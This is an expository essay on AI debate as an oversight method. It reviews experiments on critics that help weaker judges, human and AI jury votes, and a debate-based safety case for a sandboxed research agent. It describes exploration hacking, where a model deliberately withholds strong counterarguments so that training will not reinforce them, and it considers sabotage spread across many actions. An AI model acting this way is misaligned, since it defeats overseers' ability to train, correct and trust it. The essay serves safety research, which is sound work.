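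I don't think this is strong evidence against the protocol. Both debaters started as copies of a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities rather than to win points from the prover, so its incentives differed from those in the theorem. The experiment shows that a proof about the best possible play is little help in predicting what a particular training run will produce.

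### Debaters that hold back their best arguments

Two copies of a model can have the same abilities and still be unequal debaters if one copy does not use those abilities. Training can reinforce only what a model tries. If Bob never tries the objection that would expose Alice's false argument, that objection never earns a reward, and training reinforces the false argument instead.

This can happen by accident, when training settles on a fairly good strategy and no small change leads to a better one. It could also be deliberate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training will not reinforce them. For instance, it might leave out good counterarguments that it does not want people to know about.

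In both cases the scores stop rising, as they would if the debaters had reached their best play. The solver and critic in the Google DeepMind experiment also stopped improving, but we can't tell from a flat curve whether either had better arguments available. A judge who knew only what Bob was capable of would then trust Bob's silence too much.

Developers can use a document called a safety case to explain, with evidence, why they consider a system safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The case for its safety has four main claims:

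1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play this well, the agent's answers are nearly always correct.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim requires exploration guarantees, which is Buhl and colleagues' term for evidence that the debaters are not missing out on large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against Alice. If Alice's score hardly falls, Alice was probably not holding back. But the score would also hardly fall if Bob were holding back, so the test works only if Bob really tries.

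Researchers could also let a trusted model make many attempts and see how much its best one improves on the rest. This gives a minimum for what a debater should be able to discover with more training, although a weaker trusted model may miss the strongest arguments. Buhl and colleagues expect researchers will also need new ways to examine what happens inside a model. One advantage they see in asking for exploration guarantees is that developers would only have to show that the model was not passing up much reward, without having to define or detect a hidden plan to deceive them.

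Exploration guarantees are useful only if the reward favours the truth, which is the second claim. That claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, human judgements that are not systematically wrong, and some protection against inconsistency between branches. Alice might define a word one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a person who sees only the final subclaim would not notice. Some protocols, but not prover-estimator debate, deal with this by cross-examination, in which Bob can question a separate copy of Alice that does not know which branch the debate has followed.

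For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much damage as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session with an average error rate of 1%, the company should expect about ten harmful actions, and sometimes a few more. The argument works only if serious sabotage would take many more harmful actions than that, and if the agent cannot carry a plan from one session to the next. It does not cover uses where a single wrong action could be disastrous, because the company cannot predict from a low average error rate which action will be wrong.

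## Making the judge check claims, and using several judges

An honest debater who finds the flaw in an argument still has to get the judge to act on it. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made its own mistake of logic, and only one came down to poor debating by the honest side. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge did nothing with it. (In 12 debates on general-knowledge questions the causes were more mixed, and half of the questions were ambiguous.)

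A better advocate would not have helped much in the logic debates, but it might have helped to have the judge check the advocates' claims and to use more than one judge.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates in which one model, the proposer, solves a problem and a second copy of it, the critic, assesses whether the solution is right and is free to agree. A weaker model then decides whether to accept the solution. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a milder form of consultancy than Michael and colleagues used, because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

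The problems were 976 programming tasks that hidden tests could mark and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce one exact output grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private information to reveal.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For right answers, the F1 score is

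F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where, as before, TP counts right answers accepted, FP wrong ones accepted and FN right ones rejected. The same formula gives a score for spotting wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because it scores 0.86 on the right answers and zero on the wrong ones.

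They tested five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairings, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the other two pairings the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The table gives the plain error rates.

| Debater / judge | Judge's errors, answer only | Judge's errors, proposer's defence | Judge's errors, debate with critic | Critic's own errors | Wrong answers the critic objected to |
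|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% | 20.3% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% | 63% |

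In the first three rows, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge made when shown only the answer. In the fourth it made more, and in the fifth only slightly fewer. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A more obvious measure, whether a debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict which critics helped, because this was true of every debater, including the two whose criticism did not help.

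The judges in the first three rows accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the proposer's defence, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. For training, reducing wrongful acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections, because a model that earns reward for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

The critic's agreement can be useful too. The Claude critic objected to only 49% of wrong answers, hardly more than the gpt-oss critic, but its judge, Opus 4.5, was much worse alone than the gpt-oss critic's judge. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected about a third of the right ones, but it rejected almost none of them after reading the critic's opening statement. How much a judge can learn from a critic's agreement therefore depends on how well the judge does alone, as well as on how many flaws the critic finds.

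### Checking a claim or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues propose a second condition, that the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. One programming task asked for a tree diagram whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program accepted some totals that are too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge approved the program because it worked on the examples in the problem statement. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked out that a tree with three points has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, devised a test that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

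A different judge, gpt-oss-20B, ignored an equally good objection. The program failed when the input was zero, and the critic named this input. The judge wrote out a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero, though the code had no such rule, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three judges that benefited from a critic had checked something in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, depending on the format. For gpt-oss-20B, that rate fell from 82% when it heard only the proposer's defence to 31% in a full debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B is too large for a few mislabelled transcripts to explain.

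Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which mattered. The error rates suggest that the critic's advantage might be enough. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that always copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well. gpt-oss-20B also checked far less once it had a critic, yet made almost the same number of mistakes. A better test would pair a good critic with a judge that doesn't check, and a poor critic with a careful judge.

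Checking should matter more when the critic is unreliable. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row correctly in reply, but the critic repeated the accusation. A judge that copied this critic would have rejected a correct answer, which checking the row would have prevented. Critics objected to correct answers in only 1% to 2% of all puzzle debates, but in 3% to 11% of the programming debates. In those debates, an invented account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that cannot run it.

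### Telling the judge to check

The simplest way to make a judge check more is to tell it to. In their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues told the judge on programming tasks to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, and find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. When they removed these instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose by about 8 points in the conditions without a critic and barely changed in the conditions with one.

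The instructions had apparently encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge rejected the program, describing a bug that would occur when a certain value was −1, although the line of code above prevented that. It then gave two contradictory accounts of what the program would print. An active judge in court can do similar damage by explaining the law wrongly.

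Removing the instructions had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, lowering its score by 2 to 7 points. This was partly because it more often failed to give a verdict in the required format. The same instruction to check can help one judge and harm another, so developers would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

Elasky and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a narrower instruction that tells the judge to compare the proposer's approach with the critic's and name the check that would best distinguish them. This is meant to prevent a common mistake on the puzzles. In at least 89% of the wrongful acceptances they reviewed, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that it worked on the proposer's own examples, without asking whether it was the right rule.

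### One critique or a longer exchange

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Stopping after that statement cost about $0.13 per puzzle for the Gemini models, compared with $0.49 for a full debate, not counting the original answer. In a preliminary test on the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help. Having two independent proposers each defend their own answer made no detectable difference with one judge and lowered the score by about 6 points with the other.

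The reply did matter in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, where it helped the weaker judge resist a critic that invented quotations. Even with the reply, the weaker judge became less reliable during training. Its reliability fell about as fast as the normal judge's did without a reply, but started lower. The two results are compatible because the critics had different training and incentives. Elasky and colleagues used models without further training and told them that the critic and the proposer could both win, so the critic had little reason to bluff. Kenton and colleagues' critic had learned from thousands of verdicts what would beat the solver. One critique may be enough to grade an answer today, but a critic trained on the judge's verdicts may need an opponent that can reply.

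A critic can partly substitute for a larger judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better without one. With a critic, the two judges scored almost the same (0.83 and 0.84). The smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge with only the proposer (0.81).

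### Testing the critic and the judge before use

Elasky and colleagues propose a test that developers could run before relying on a critic:

1. Collect a small set of answers from the kind of task in question, and find out which are right.
2. Measure how often the critic and the judge, working separately, classify them correctly.
3. Read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether it checks the critic's claims.
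4. Use the critic only if it has a clear advantage and the judge makes use of it.

This comes close to measuring an advocate's chance of finding a flaw, but a small set of answers may not be enough. If two equally good models each misjudge 20% of answers and their mistakes are unrelated, a test on 100 answers will often show a gap of five or six points between them by luck.

The test also needs a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment with a popular set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the share of wrong programs that the judge accepted to 90%, from 30% when it saw only the answer. The team traced this to faults in the tasks and flagged 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the automatic test required nine. Both debaters' programs produced ten and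 the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong.

Research questions that nobody can answer yet have no answer key, so developers would have to measure the critic on easier questions and assume that its advantage carries over. They would also have to repeat the measurement during training, because a critic that starts out agreeing with sound answers may learn to object to everything, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did.

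The rule is based on five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and two of them were the only ones tested on puzzles, so general ability or something about the puzzles could explain part of the pattern. It still makes the most sense to measure the critic's advantage first, since a judge can hardly gain from the opinion of a critic that knows no more than it does.

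### Votes among human judges

Several judges might catch mistakes that one would miss. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 507 people and a range of AI models judge claims about unfamiliar technology. Debate raised individual people's accuracy by 16 points, moving 21% of them from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% the other way. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it made them much more confident.

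The researchers then sorted people who had read the same debate, but had never met as a group, into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Gains of 19 points look better than the 16 points for individuals, but some of this comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three people are each right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

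p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

The majority's chance of being right is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. Voting therefore makes the improvement from a debate look larger when judges are mostly wrong before it and mostly right after it. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of people were right after reading the debate. At that rate, the formula predicts about 63% for the majority, which is almost exactly what happened.

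A panel of three would gain only a few points over one person, at three times the cost. With only 72 groups, the 65.3% could easily be off by ten points either way, so the experiment does not establish even that gain. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is even less certain, because it rests on a difference of two groups (47 correct instead of 45).

Confidence did help predict who was right. In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further review. But the supervisor would have to use confidence ratings given before any discussion, because when groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, their average confidence rose from 66% to 71% while their accuracy stayed at about 62%.

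### AI panels and the pull of the majority

AI panels did worse. Carro and colleagues instructed each AI judge to begin with either a true or a false general belief about the topic, then formed panels of three or seven in which one belief outnumbered the other by one judge. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, accuracy did not rise significantly after the debate under either kind of voting. With three judges, the simple majority was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it.

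The design made this result likely. In half of the panels, the experimenters had given most of the judges a false belief, and a vote cannot correct an error that most voters share unless the debate changes their minds. The result is a good reason to be wary of panels whose members share a bias, but it is weak evidence about panels whose members make unrelated mistakes.

Discussion was riskier than voting. When three judges had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels that started with a correct majority, where accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. Even when judges didn't have to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority, because they were following the larger group whether or not it was right.

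Judges in the minority also gave way more often when they were correct than when they were mistaken. In panels of three copies, 26% of minority judges with the correct answer abandoned it, while 18% of those with a wrong answer switched to the correct one. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. This happened even though the correct judges were slightly more confident in their answers than the mistaken ones.

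Carro and colleagues offer two explanations. The false position may have been more persuasive, which would count against the assumption that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Or the judges may have kept more firmly to the false belief they had been told to hold, even though the instructions for both beliefs had the same form. Those instructions told each judge to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise it for good reasons, which a model could interpret in different ways. In the panels of three, the difference could also be due to chance once the researchers took confidence into account.

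The pattern reversed in panels that combined five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with a made-up personal background. In mixed panels of seven, only 11% of the minority judges who were right gave in to the majority, while 28% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but made no significant difference in panels of seven copies of the same model.

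The models and the personal backgrounds changed together, so it is unclear which produced the improvement. The mixed panels also started out more accurate, perhaps because some models were less affected by the false belief. The researchers did not try voting with mixed panels, which would have been the natural comparison with the human groups. When the mix stayed the same, panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

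### Mistakes that every judge shares

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found even less benefit from voting among different models. They took the five best of 16 small AI judges and tried every possible panel of three. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and voting added about 0.06 points. Three equally accurate judges with unrelated mistakes would have been right about 97% of the time, so these judges must have failed mostly on the same items. The judges also had the reference answer, which makes the task more like marking than judging a debate. Discussion among the judges lowered accuracy in every version the researchers tried.

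Carro and colleagues credit Voudouris and colleagues (2026) with a theoretical argument for using juries against a debater that exploits a judge's systematic errors. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, and a dishonest debater can find out which. With three judges whose weaknesses are unrelated, the debater must fool at least two, and only 2.8% of false claims will do that. If the judges share their weaknesses, the figure stays at 10% however many judges there are. Even 2.8% may be enough for a debater that can choose its claim. Carro and colleagues could not test this because they assigned the statements their debaters argued for.

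They also didn't test whether a panel can make up for a weak advocate, since both sides were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It may not, because all the members of a panel read the same debate, so if the honest debater never mentions the decisive fact, they all lack it. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a panel might have corrected some of the wrong decisions in which the judge overlooked something clear. It would have had much more trouble where the honest debater had missed important evidence, because two extra readers of the transcript would not have seen it either. A second critic with access to the story might have found it, but neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues compared adding a critic with adding a judge.
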